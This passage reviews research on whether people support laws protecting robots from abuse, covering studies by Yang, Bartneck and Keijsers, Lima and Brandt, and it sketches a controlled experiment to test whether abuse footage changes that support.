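Most viewers of the spider robot, whether more or less progressive, rejected laws to protect robots. Several said that property law already covered them. Among the 68 less progressive viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid, about 40 per cent supported some form of protection and 60 per cent opposed it. The 63 more progressive viewers of these robots reacted with the most anger and sorrow, but many would support laws only if circumstances changed, for example if robots became sentient or families began to treat them as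 members. Apparently the footage had not convinced them that the robot they saw could already feel.

Some people supported regulation for reasons other than the robot's interests. One viewer of the spider worried that mistreating robots would train people to see living beings as less than persons. A law against robot abuse would satisfy this viewer without giving robots any rights. Researchers who asked only whether people support such a law would count this viewer as a supporter of robot rights.

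Even people who think a robot can be wronged may not want it to have many rights. Bartneck and Keijsers describe an earlier study in which children met Robovie, a humanoid robot, and then saw it protest as it went into a closet. Just over half of the 15-year-olds objected to shutting Robovie away or to crushing it once nobody needed it. Most did not think it should receive wages or vote, and fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. Bartneck and Keijsers compare this to common views of animals, which people can own and even kill but may not mistreat.

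None of this shows that watching abuse made anyone more favourable to legal protection. Everyone in Yang and colleagues' study saw a robot abused, so the 40 per cent has no comparison group. Lima and colleagues found that people on average supported protecting robots from cruelty before reading or watching anything about it. In Brandt's experiment, seeing more of the digital copy's ordeal had no detectable effect on students' general views of sentient AI.

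A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show half the participants footage of a humanoid robot being kicked and the other half footage of the same robot walking, then ask everyone whether they would support a law against robot abuse. If the footage of kicking raised support from 40 to 50 per cent, they would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. They should also ask supporters whether they want the law for the robots' sake or for other people's.
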